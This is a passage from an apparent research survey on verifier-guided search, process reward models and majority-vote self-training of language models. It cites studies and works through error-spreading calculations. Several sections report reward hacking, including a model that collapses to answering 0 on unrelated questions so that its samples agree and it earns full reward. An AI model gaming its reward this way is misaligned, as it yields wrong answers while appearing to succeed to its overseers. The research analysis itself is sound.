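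This suggests searching until K is about log(pM). Stopping earlier wastes information in the data, while searching further increasingly means choosing among answers the data gives no information about. For best-of-n, the number of candidates should therefore grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. If p were one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons would support a K of about 5.7, or a choice among roughly 800 answers. But a developer can't look up p, which describes how far preferences about one question carry over to others.

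In the model, a policy that makes ideal use of its data never gets worse, and its gain levels off. A real reward model also gives high scores to some answers unlike anything in its training data, and these answers can make the gain fall instead.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and searched among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) for the test to separate them. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, √(log M) fitted better than log M. It still explained about 95% or more of the variation when noise changed a third of the labels.

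Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so improving evaluation through more comparisons alone requires a very large number of them. The experiments are a limited guide to practice for two reasons. The number of questions grew with the number of comparisons, at 300 comparisons per question, so the effects of quantity and variety are hard to separate. The main fits also concern the height of the peak, so the advice on when to stop rests mostly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

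### One wrong score in a tree

Best-of-n waits for complete answers before it discards any. A search over steps discards partial answers along the way, so it can lose the right answer before anyone has written it. In the counting problem, the policy might propose two ways to begin:

```
How many numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by 2 or 3?
├── A. Add the two counts, then subtract the overlap
│      verifier's score 0.6; 9 in 10 continuations reach 400
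└── B. Add the two counts
       verifier's score 0.7; every continuation reaches 500
```

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial solution drops A and continues from B. However many continuations it then generates, all of them will end in 500, so even a perfect check of the final answers comes too late. AlphaZero's search doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its exploration term eventually sends some simulations back to neglected moves.

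Longer solutions give the verifier more chances to discard every correct path. If it has a 5% chance of doing so at each step, and its errors at different steps are independent, a correct path survives 10 steps about 60% of the time and 30 steps about 21% of the time. Keeping several paths lowers the chance of losing all the correct ones at each step, but it helps less if the verifier makes the same error about all of them.

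### Where guided search loses its lead

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this kind of search with repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the problem many times from the beginning. The study used two 7-billion-parameter language models. At each step, the search generated eight candidates for every path it would keep, and a verifier chose which to continue. Some verifiers estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, while others judged whether the latest step was correct.

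Yu and colleagues counted a problem as covered if at least one finished solution was right. With one finished solution per problem, search covered many more problems than sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, search guided by the step-judging verifier led by more than 20 percentage points, but sampling had overtaken it by the time each problem had 16 solutions. On the harder MATH problems, search guided by estimated chances of success lost its lead at 4 solutions per problem and was about 20 points behind at 32.

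The next table shows the difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling on MATH, for DeepSeekMath 7B with a verifier that estimated the chance of success. "Unfamiliar" means the training data for both the model and the verifier excluded problems of that difficulty.

| Problems | With 1 solution | With 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
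| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Repeated sampling makes 32 separate attempts, so an early mistake spoils only one of them. The 32 solutions from a search may descend from a few early steps, and a verifier error at those steps can spoil them all. To find out how often this happened, Yu and colleagues completed partial solutions several times and checked whether any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the model had produced one or more promising paths at some step, but the verifier had discarded them all.

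More search does more harm on hard problems because correct paths make up a smaller share of the candidates, so more wrong paths might outscore them. The failures were concentrated at steps where correct paths were scarce. On unfamiliar problems, the verifier also has to score solutions unlike those in its training data, as in extremal Goodhart. Search with a large budget is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where developers have the most reason to use it.

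Coverage favors repeated sampling, however, because it assumes that something can later pick out the correct solution. That is realistic for a formal proof but not for an essay. Yu and colleagues also didn't test larger verifiers or more training data, either of which might reduce the errors.

More search can also make a single final answer less accurate. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a process verifier choose the best of N candidates at each step for a model with 72 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 70.0% with 2 candidates to 57.7% with 24. When they also trained the verifier on pairs of consecutive steps, so it could learn that a later step sometimes repairs an earlier one, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 80.0% instead. In another experiment, they used ordinary process verifiers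 trained on automatically generated labels. With one 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 23.3% with 2 candidates to 70.0% with 512, but with a smaller model it peaked at 46.6% with 64 candidates and fell to 37.7% with 512.

### Verifiers that approve plausible mistakes

Process verifiers often approve incorrect steps, which is the kind of error that hurts search most. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call this overcredit bias in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. On PRMBench, a benchmark for step-level judgments, the widely used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones.

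Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a large collection of solutions with human labels for each step, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect even if many of its other steps are correct. Standard training scores a verifier on each step separately, so the verifier can do well by approving most steps that look reasonable. GenPRM-7B does not have this bias. It rejected 74% of incorrect steps, but also nearly half of the correct ones.

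Wrongly approving an answer does more lasting damage to best-of-n than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose the verifier only approves or rejects, and the search picks at random among the approved answers. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and let α now stand for the share of wrong answers the verifier approves. If it approves every correct answer, then as the search grows, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

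p / (p + (1 − p)α).

When a verifier approves some wrong answers, generating more answers doesn't change the share of approved answers that are correct. If the verifier rejects some correct answers but never approves a wrong one, a large enough search will still find an approved answer, and that answer will be correct.

The ceiling is much lower on hard questions. With α at 0.69, the ceiling is 77% for a question the policy gets right 70% of the time, but only 14% for one it gets right 10% of the time. Reducing α to 0.47 raises these ceilings to 83% and 19%. In the formula, accuracy levels off because an approve-or-reject score cannot rank one approved answer above another. With graded scores, wrong answers can get the highest scores and accuracy can fall, as it did in the "verified twice" example.

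To reduce the bias, Agrawal and colleagues trained a verifier on comparisons between a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial solution. They added difficult comparisons by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early. For instance, the final root of a quadratic equation may be right but doesn't follow from the first line of working. The share of wrong steps the verifier approved fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Best-of-n and guided search both became more accurate on mathematics and programming problems, but the verifier still approves almost half of all wrong steps, so the highest accuracy they can reach on hard questions remains low.

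### Searches that can recover from errors

A simple fix is to trust the verifier less. Yu and colleagues sampled partial solutions at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always keeping the top scorers. This raised the chance of keeping a promising path at each selection step, by up to 11.8 percentage points on unfamiliar problems. Pessimistic selection tries to correct the scores by lowering them for branches where the evaluator has little evidence.

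*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a search that ranks partial answers by the policy's own estimated probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. If the policy produces the right next step with probability 1/C, ordinary beam search may need on the order of C² samples at each step to keep it, because with fewer samples, unlikely steps that happen to turn up can crowd it out. Discarding steps that appear too rarely in the samples reduces the requirement to nearly C. The proof for ordinary beam search assumes many millions of possible next steps, which is far more than the number of word fragments in a typical model's vocabulary but plausible if each step is a whole sentence.

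The improvement also depends on the strong assumption that, at every depth, the correct partial answer is more probable under the policy, on average per step, than every competing one. He and colleagues construct a case where this assumption fails and a search that keeps one path discards the best answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. On a hard question, the policy may well give a wrong approach a higher probability, and filtering out unlikely steps could then remove the right approach.

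Backtracking lets the search return to steps it has already passed. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) first show how small errors accumulate without it. In their example, a policy writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. Guided by a perfect verifier, the policy would write equal numbers of a's and b's on average. Suppose the verifier instead overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%. The guided policy then chooses a with probability 52.4% at each step instead of 50%. Over 400 letters that adds about 10 extra a's, which is as large as the normal random variation between strings. In general, the distortion grows with the error times the square root of the length, until the output is quite different from what it should be.

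The VGB algorithm treats writing an answer as a random walk on the tree of partial answers. From any partial answer, the walk can add a step or delete the last one. The weight for adding a step is the policy's probability for that step multiplied by the verifier's score for the longer answer. The weight for deleting the last step is the verifier's score for the current answer. The walk stays where it is half the time to ensure that it settles into a stable distribution.

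The errors in intermediate scores cancel because each score affects movement in both directions. If the verifier overrates a partial answer threefold, the weights for entering it from the previous step and for going back are both three times too high. In the long run, the walk visits complete answers in proportion to their probability under the policy multiplied by their final reward. If the final reward is exact, errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes but not which answers it eventually visits most often.

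Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this happens reasonably quickly if every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For an answer with H steps, the number of moves grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer, so the developer may have to run it about H times, for a total of about H³ moves. Simpler sampling of complete answers can take time that grows exponentially with H.

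Overcredit bias fits this assumption badly. If a partial solution has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the right answer and the verifier gives it 0.7, the score is 700 times too high. The factor (1 + ε)⁴ is then about 240 billion. The walk may finish much sooner than this, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. If a partial solution can't reach a correct answer at all, no positive score satisfies the assumption.

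A second theorem requires the scores to be accurate only on average over the answers the search should produce, and it doesn't need an exact final reward. Its guarantee is weaker. Most good answers are produced with probability not too far below what it should be, but the walk may also produce bad answers, so the developer still needs a reliable way to pick out the good ones. The bound on running time grows as H⁵.

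In experiments, VGB followed the intended distribution more closely than step-by-step sampling on the letter task. It also balanced accuracy and variety better than the alternatives when completing strings of nested brackets. When writing tests for simple Python functions, it matched the target distribution of test lengths better but differed little on two other measures. These tasks are much simpler than competition mathematics, and VGB usually needed more computation. The Python task also provided exact final rewards, which a learned reward model cannot do.

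## How training on selected branches turns an error into a habit

Training a policy on a wrong answer that search selected makes the policy produce that answer more often, so the answer appears more often among the candidates in the next search. How quickly the error spreads depends on the evaluator and on how closely the policy learns to imitate the search.

### From 10% to 99.9% in three rounds

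Suppose a policy gives a certain wrong answer 10% of the time, and the evaluator always scores that answer highest. Best-of-four returns it unless all four samples miss it, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The search therefore returns the wrong answer 34% of the time. If training makes the policy match the output of its own search, the wrong answer now has a probability of 0.34, and the next round starts from there. Each round replaces the probability p with

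1 − (1 − p)⁴,

so p goes from 0.10 to 0.34, then 0.81, then 0.999.

Each search compares only four answers, but three rounds have the same effect as one search among 64. The best of four winners, each the best of its own four, is the best of 16, and a third round raises that to 64. Ten rounds would match a search among about a million answers.

Even a very rare error can become the usual answer this way. A wrong answer that starts with a probability of 0.1% reaches 64% after five rounds and 98% after six.

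The calculation assumes that the policy imitates the search perfectly and that the evaluator never changes. In real training, each round usually moves the policy only part of the way toward the search. The last column of the table shows the results if each round closes a quarter of the gap between the policy's current probability and the search's.

| Rounds | Perfect imitation | A quarter of the way |
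|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.35 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | 0.82 |
| 13 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |

Weaker imitation of the selected branches delays the outcome but doesn't change it, because best-of-four selection returns the wrong answer more often than the policy does until the policy produces only that answer. The delay gives the developer more time to notice the problem and stop training.

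A penalty on KL divergence can change the final outcome of training. Let β be the strength of the penalty and Δ the amount by which the wrong answer outscores the right one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard formula to self-rewarding models. By that formula, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the wrong answer's starting odds by e^(Δ/β). In the original counting problem, the reward model gave tidy wrong solutions 0.9 and correct ones 0.8, so Δ is 0.1. If β is also 0.1, a wrong answer that starts at 10% rises to 23% and stays there.

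This limit holds only while the policy's reference point stays the same. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. In the example, each replacement would let the odds of the wrong answer grow by the same factor again, raising its probability to 45% and then 69%. DeepSeek also set the penalty coefficient to only 0.001.

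Suppose the developer discovers the fault and repairs the evaluator so that it always scores the right answer highest. Best-of-four then returns the wrong answer only if all four samples give it, so each round reduces the wrong answer's probability from p to p⁴. If the repair comes after the second round, when that probability is 0.81, two more rounds bring it below 0.05. If the repair comes one round later, when the probability is 0.999, getting below 0.05 takes six rounds, because at first only about one in 200 groups of four samples contains a right answer for the evaluator to select.

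### When the agent's own agreement is the reward

Answer keys take a lot of work to write, and perhaps nobody can write one for the hardest questions. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, trains a policy without them. The policy answers each question several times, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the group's most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. With this majority-vote reward, the policy evaluates its own answers.

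Suppose a question has only two plausible answers, the policy gives the wrong one with probability p, and five samples vote. The wrong answer wins with three, four or five votes, so its chance of winning is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If p is 0.60, this comes to about 0.68. If training makes the policy match the result of the vote, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.81 in the next round and 0.95 in the one after.

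The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. A right answer that starts at 0.60 rises through the same values, and a wrong answer that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.32, 0.19 and then 0.05. Unlike a faulty fixed evaluator, a vote also protects against rare errors, since a wrong answer with a probability of 0.10 wins fewer than one vote in 100.

Larger votes speed up the process in both directions. With 65 samples, an answer with probability 0.60 wins about 95% of votes in the first round. But going from five samples to six changes nothing. *Co-RL* (2026), which analyzes self-rewarding models and proposes training several models on each other's votes, notes that an even-sized vote with random tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as a vote with one sample fewer.

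Majority-vote training can raise accuracy considerably before it does any visible harm. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the policy gives one of the two answers 60% of the time. If this more likely answer is right on 70 of the questions, the policy's average accuracy is 54%. Training pushes the probability of the more likely answer towards 100% on every question, so accuracy rises towards 70%. The policy also becomes nearly certain to answer the other 30 questions wrongly.

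That 70% is the accuracy a large vote would have had before training. If training on one question didn't affect answers to others, vote training couldn't exceed that accuracy. The available gain differs greatly between models. On AIME 2024, the competition DeepSeek used to test R1-Zero, voting raised the accuracy of the finished R1 from 79.8% to 86.7%. For OpenAI's much weaker GPT-4o, a vote over 64 samples raised accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

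### Why the leading answer approaches certainty

The five-sample example assumes perfect imitation, but small training steps lead to the same place under certain conditions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state a proposition they call "Model Collapse". Under majority-vote reward, the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Their argument has three premises:

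- The policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer, so training on one question leaves the others alone.
- The penalty on KL divergence is too small to matter.
- The most frequent answer in each group of samples is also the policy's most likely answer.

The proof considers the logarithm of the leading answer's probability. Only that answer earns a reward, so its log-probability rises with every update, and it can't rise above 0, the logarithm of 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it converges to 0. This leaves a gap in the proof, because a rising sequence can converge to a value below its upper bound. For example, a probability that rises from 0.6 to 0.65 to 0.675 and so on, with each increase half the previous one, never passes 0.7.

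The size of the updates closes the gap. Under the three premises, one small update raises the log-probability by approximately

η · p · [(1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other answers],

where η is the learning rate. Suppose p never passed some level L below 1. Every update would then add at least η · p₀ · (1 − L)², where p₀ is the starting probability. Repeated additions of at least this fixed amount would eventually carry p past L, so no level below 1 can be the limit. The updates do become very small near 1, so the last stretch is slow.

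He and colleagues reach the same limit with a KL penalty included. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. If each update reached the best policy under the penalty, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) each time. With β equal to 1, an answer at 0.60 would go to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. They give this as the rate of convergence, but a single training step moves only part of the way to that policy, so it is better read as the fastest possible rate. In the limit, every solution ends in the majority answer, but the policy can still write different solutions to reach it, in their original proportions.

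The premise about sampling is the easiest to break. In a five-sample vote, an answer with probability 0.60 loses 32% of the time, and training then pushes the policy away from it. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves convergence for the average reward over all possible votes, but states that its theorem does not cover training on sampled votes. *Co-RL* shows that, with two possible answers, updates favour the current leader on average. A run of unlucky votes could still push the leader's probability below 50%, after which updates would favour the other answer on average.

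### How agreement changes the size of the updates

In group-based reinforcement learning, an answer's advantage depends on the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With majority-vote reward, both depend only on the majority share v, the fraction of samples that give the winning answer. A fraction v of the samples earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average reward is v and the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)). Each sample that supports the winner has an advantage of

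(1 − v) / √(v(1 − v)) = √((1 − v)/v),

and each dissenting sample has an advantage of

−v / √(v(1 − v)) = −√(v/(1 − v)).

Since the average reward is v, a rising reward curve in this kind of training shows that the samples agree more, but not whether they are more accurate.

How strongly the group moves the policy depends on the combined effect of its members' advantages. Suppose there are two possible answers and the winner has probability p. A unit of advantage on a supporter raises the winner's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, while a unit of negative advantage on a dissenter raises them in proportion to p. Averaged over the group, the supporters contribute √(v(1 − v)) · (1 − p) and the dissenters √(v(1 − v)) · p, for a total of √(v(1 − v)). The same expression appears in *Co-RL*'s equations.

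For a group of 16 samples, the values are as follows.

| Samples for the winner | Each supporter | Each dissenter | Combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

As v approaches 1, each supporter's advantage shrinks towards zero and the penalty on each dissenter grows. A lone dissenter among 16 receives a penalty 15 times as large as each supporter's reward. If that dissenter is the only right answer in the group, the vote gives it an advantage of −3.87, whereas an answer key would give it +3.87.

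The combined push still weakens, because there are fewer dissenting answers to penalize. If the policy gives the leading answer 99% of the time, about 85% of groups are unanimous and provide no training signal. Training on that question nearly stops, and the vote looks the same whether the settled answer is right or wrong. Something outside the vote, such as a proof checker, would have to reject a wrong answer.

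### Full reward for answering zero

Agreement does rise faster than accuracy in experiments. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems, using either majority votes or the true answers as the reward. When votes were the reward, the share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster and soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

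Voting still raised accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training with the true answers reached 62.7%, but this is an upper limit rather than a fair comparison, because the model had trained on the test answers.

In a longer test on a larger set of problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics questions and measured its accuracy on separate competition problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the competition problems fell. The training settings affected when the decline came, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

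They also tested rewards based on the model's own token probabilities, which need no vote. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of these uncertainty rewards. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the model's initial preference.

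For example, in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote reward, taking the vote over 16 samples and updating the policy on eight of them. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model was answering 0 to unrelated questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose, and on one about the maximum speed of a wheel, it reached the correct formula. In both cases the model then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward, because all its samples agreed.

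The proposition about single questions doesn't predict this collapse. Zero probably wasn't the model's most common answer to either question before training, and if questions were independent, accuracy would level off instead. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so it can learn one answer that wins every vote, which is easier than learning a consistent answer to each of thousands of questions. Zhang and colleagues had noted in 2025 that a model could exploit the vote this way by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. The vote compares only final answers, so the reward doesn't require the answer to follow from the reasoning.

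Shared parameters can also help, because the effects of wrong votes on different questions may partly cancel out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems before vote training and right on 13 of them after 20 steps.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained with majority votes, only those specialized in mathematics kept improving. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters got worse on mathematics as its reward rose. The base version of that model improved under the same reward after they had trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's reasoning supports its answers. Better initial answers may also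 have contributed, since a vote helps more when the majority is usually right.

Yang and colleagues tried to slow the model's convergence on a single answer by giving less weight to questions whose samples contained very few different answers. They also used the model's confidence to improve the vote. Together these changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by only about 1.5 points over ordinary voting. Giving less weight to a nearly unanimous question delays convergence but provides no new evidence about which answer is correct.

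### The methods DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek tried two other kinds of search-guided training early in its work on R1 and abandoned both. One rewarded intermediate reasoning steps, and the other used Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, summarizes DeepSeek's reasons.

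*DeepSeek-R1* reports that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. It also concludes that a learned model for scoring steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining, which takes substantial computing power and complicates the whole process.

Training on branches selected by a process verifier could teach a policy to repeat the verifier's errors. One widely used verifier approves 69% of incorrect steps, so a policy trained on its scores could be rewarded for steps that only look right. But this outcome isn't inevitable. Training with a process verifier in ReST-MCTS still raised the models' average accuracy, although the method's check on final answers would have removed many of the verifier's mistakes before the policy trained on them.

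Tree search failed for other reasons. A language model has far more possible continuations at each point than a chess player has moves, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each position. That limit could trap the model in a local optimum, where small changes bring no improvement but a different approach would. DeepSeek also found it hard to train an evaluator accurate enough to guide the search. The model therefore couldn't keep improving through its own searches as AlphaZero had.

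This trial is weak evidence that search turns errors into habits, because the cycle of improvement never got going. Other researchers have since returned to the idea in *DeepSearch* (2025), which used Monte Carlo tree search to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

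## Which evaluator errors survive training

The calculation in which a wrong answer rises from 10% to 99.9% in three rounds treats its question in isolation. When a neural network trains, each update combines the effects of dozens or hundreds of questions and changes parameters used for every question. A wrong score on one question may therefore have little effect on the policy's answer to it, because the other questions in the batch largely determine how the parameters change.

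This is the main objection to the four-step argument. Dylan Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang developed it for majority-vote reward in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* in October 2026. The paper begins with a result from the original TTRL experiments, where a vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training on majority votes, the model's single answers averaged above 66.4%, and the vote reached 85.2%. This would be impossible if questions were independent, so training on some problems must have improved the answers to others.

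Wilson and colleagues also measured how much training on a question changes the model's output on that same question. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small training step on one question changed the output on that question less than twice as much as a step on a different question did. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong, but by a linear approximation, the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

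### Shrinkage and misdirection

The rewards on each question tell the training algorithm to change every parameter by some amount. These changes form a vector, with a length and a direction, and the update is the sum of the vectors for all questions in the batch. Let T be the update that true labels would produce and V the update that votes produce from the same answers. Then

V = (1 − b)T + M,

where M is perpendicular to T. The *shrinkage* b is the part of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts like a lower learning rate, so training is slower but heads the same way. The *misdirection* M moves the policy somewhere that true labels would not have taken it.

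V and T differ only because of questions where the vote is wrong, so the size of M depends on how the errors on those questions add up. If B vectors each have length s, and the average cosine between pairs of them is ρ, the squared length of their sum is

B·s² + B(B − 1)·ρ·s² = B·s²·[1 + (B − 1)ρ].

The B·s² term comes from the vectors' own lengths, and the rest comes from the pairs. If ρ is zero, the sum has length s√B, which is how far someone typically ends up from their starting point after B steps of length s in random directions. If the vectors share even a weak common direction, the pair terms dominate once B is well above 1/ρ, and the length grows in proportion to B.

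The vectors from true labels share a direction, since much of what helps on one mathematics problem helps on others. If the errors don't share one, they grow as √B while the signal grows as B, so the ratio of error to signal falls as 1/√B. Suppose the vote is wrong on 30% of questions, error vectors are as long as true ones, and the true vectors have an average cosine of 0.02. Misdirection, as a fraction of the true update's length, is then as follows:

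| Questions per update | Errors with no common direction | Errors as aligned as the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

No batch size brings the misdirection in the last column below 0.30. Errors with no common direction have less effect as the batch grows, however frequent they are.

Random mistakes in individual labels are the simplest case. Suppose an evaluator flips each 0-or-1 reward r with probability ε. The average reward becomes

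(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

The constant ε disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. The expected update is therefore 1 − 2ε times the true one. Flipping 30% of labels leaves 40% of the update, pointing in the right direction. (The proof covers rewards with only the group average subtracted, without the division by the standard deviation.)

### Measurements on five models

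To test whether wrong votes have a common direction, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled answer. They could then calculate the update that any set of rewards would have produced from the same answers.

Even perfect labels give somewhat different updates on different questions. The study therefore split the questions in half and compared the true-label updates from the two halves. It then repeated the comparison using labels from votes for one half. In the table, 1 means two updates point in the same direction. The last column estimates what the agreement would be with unlimited questions, and sampling error can push this estimate slightly above 1.

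| Model | True labels against true labels | Votes against true labels | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

Votes matched true labels about as well as true labels matched each other. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between errors on different questions was at most 0.0004, roughly what a random reward produces. The average cosine between true updates was 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. At 0.022, the common direction starts to dominate once a batch has around 50 questions, and the training batches had 256.

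These comparisons leave out questions where every sampled answer is wrong. True labels provide no signal on those questions, so there is no true update to compare with, but a majority vote can still reward the most common wrong answer. Only 164 of the 256 questions in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch had both right and wrong answers and entered the comparison. The study therefore offers the least evidence about the hardest questions, where the majority is most likely to be wrong.

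### The same error rate with a shared rule

Wilson and colleagues ran an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their direction. They started with true labels and flipped a share of them, either at random or by a length-based rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They then estimated how well the resulting update agreed with the true update.

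| Share flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When the rule flips 30% of labels, the update points slightly away from the true update. An evaluator that labels 70% of answers correctly can therefore train a policy in the wrong direction, because its mistakes favour short answers on every question. The preference for tidy solutions in the counting problem could have the same effect, since a reward model can favour tidiness on any question.

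The value for an ordinary learned reward model was 0.98, with an interval entirely below 1. The deviation is small, but larger batches don't remove it. This measurement also covers only the start of training, when even a flawed reward model usually improves quality. The deviation may grow as the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates.

### Why vote training can still collapse

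Two training runs can have updates that point the same way at every step and still produce different policies. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions twice, once with rewards from majority votes and once with rewards from true labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with vote rewards and 26.2 with true labels. Vote training mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap, so misdirected individual updates probably don't explain it.

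Errors also built up slightly from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates and 0.001 for a random reward. By the same formula for sums, if these cosines and the vector lengths stayed constant, the ratio of accumulated error to accumulated signal would level off at about 27% of its single-step value (√(0.03/0.40)). Drift of that size would not ruin a model, so a collapse requires the errors to become more alike as training continues.

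The collapsed runs fit this explanation. The model that answered 0 to unrelated science questions made the same error on all of them, so its errors had a common direction. The other long run had repeated its questions about four times when it collapsed. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when questions repeat so often that errors on them accumulate, and in subjects with common misconceptions, where one false belief produces wrong votes on many questions. They tested neither prediction. Their runs lasted about 20 steps, while the collapses came after 500 and 1,000 steps. By step 20, the share of answers that the grading program could read had already dropped from 84% at step 8 to 75%.

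They recommend taking votes from the current policy and training on fresh, varied questions. Labels from the original, frozen model were nearly as accurate but reproduced much less of the true update. The training evidence comes from a single Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### A task with an exact measure of quality

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven faulty evaluators on a task where a program can calculate the true quality of every answer.

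The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control program. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, and an ordered list of rules allows or blocks it. The model must state the decision and cite the features responsible. Because only 124,416 combinations of feature values exist, a computer can check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of feature values that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if any value is removed from the set. For example, if a rule blocks confidential files sent to outside addresses, "confidential" and "outside address" together could form such a reason.

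True quality depends on precision P, the share of cited features that belong to a real reason, and recall R, the share of a real reason's features that the explanation cites. The score is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length and for a wrong decision. If a real reason has three features, an explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. If it also cites five others, precision falls to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

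Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each evaluator, while the exact program also scored every answer. They then tested the trained models on 96 requests whose rule lists the model had not seen in training. Training on exact scores raised quality from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 across two runs (0.838 and 0.905).

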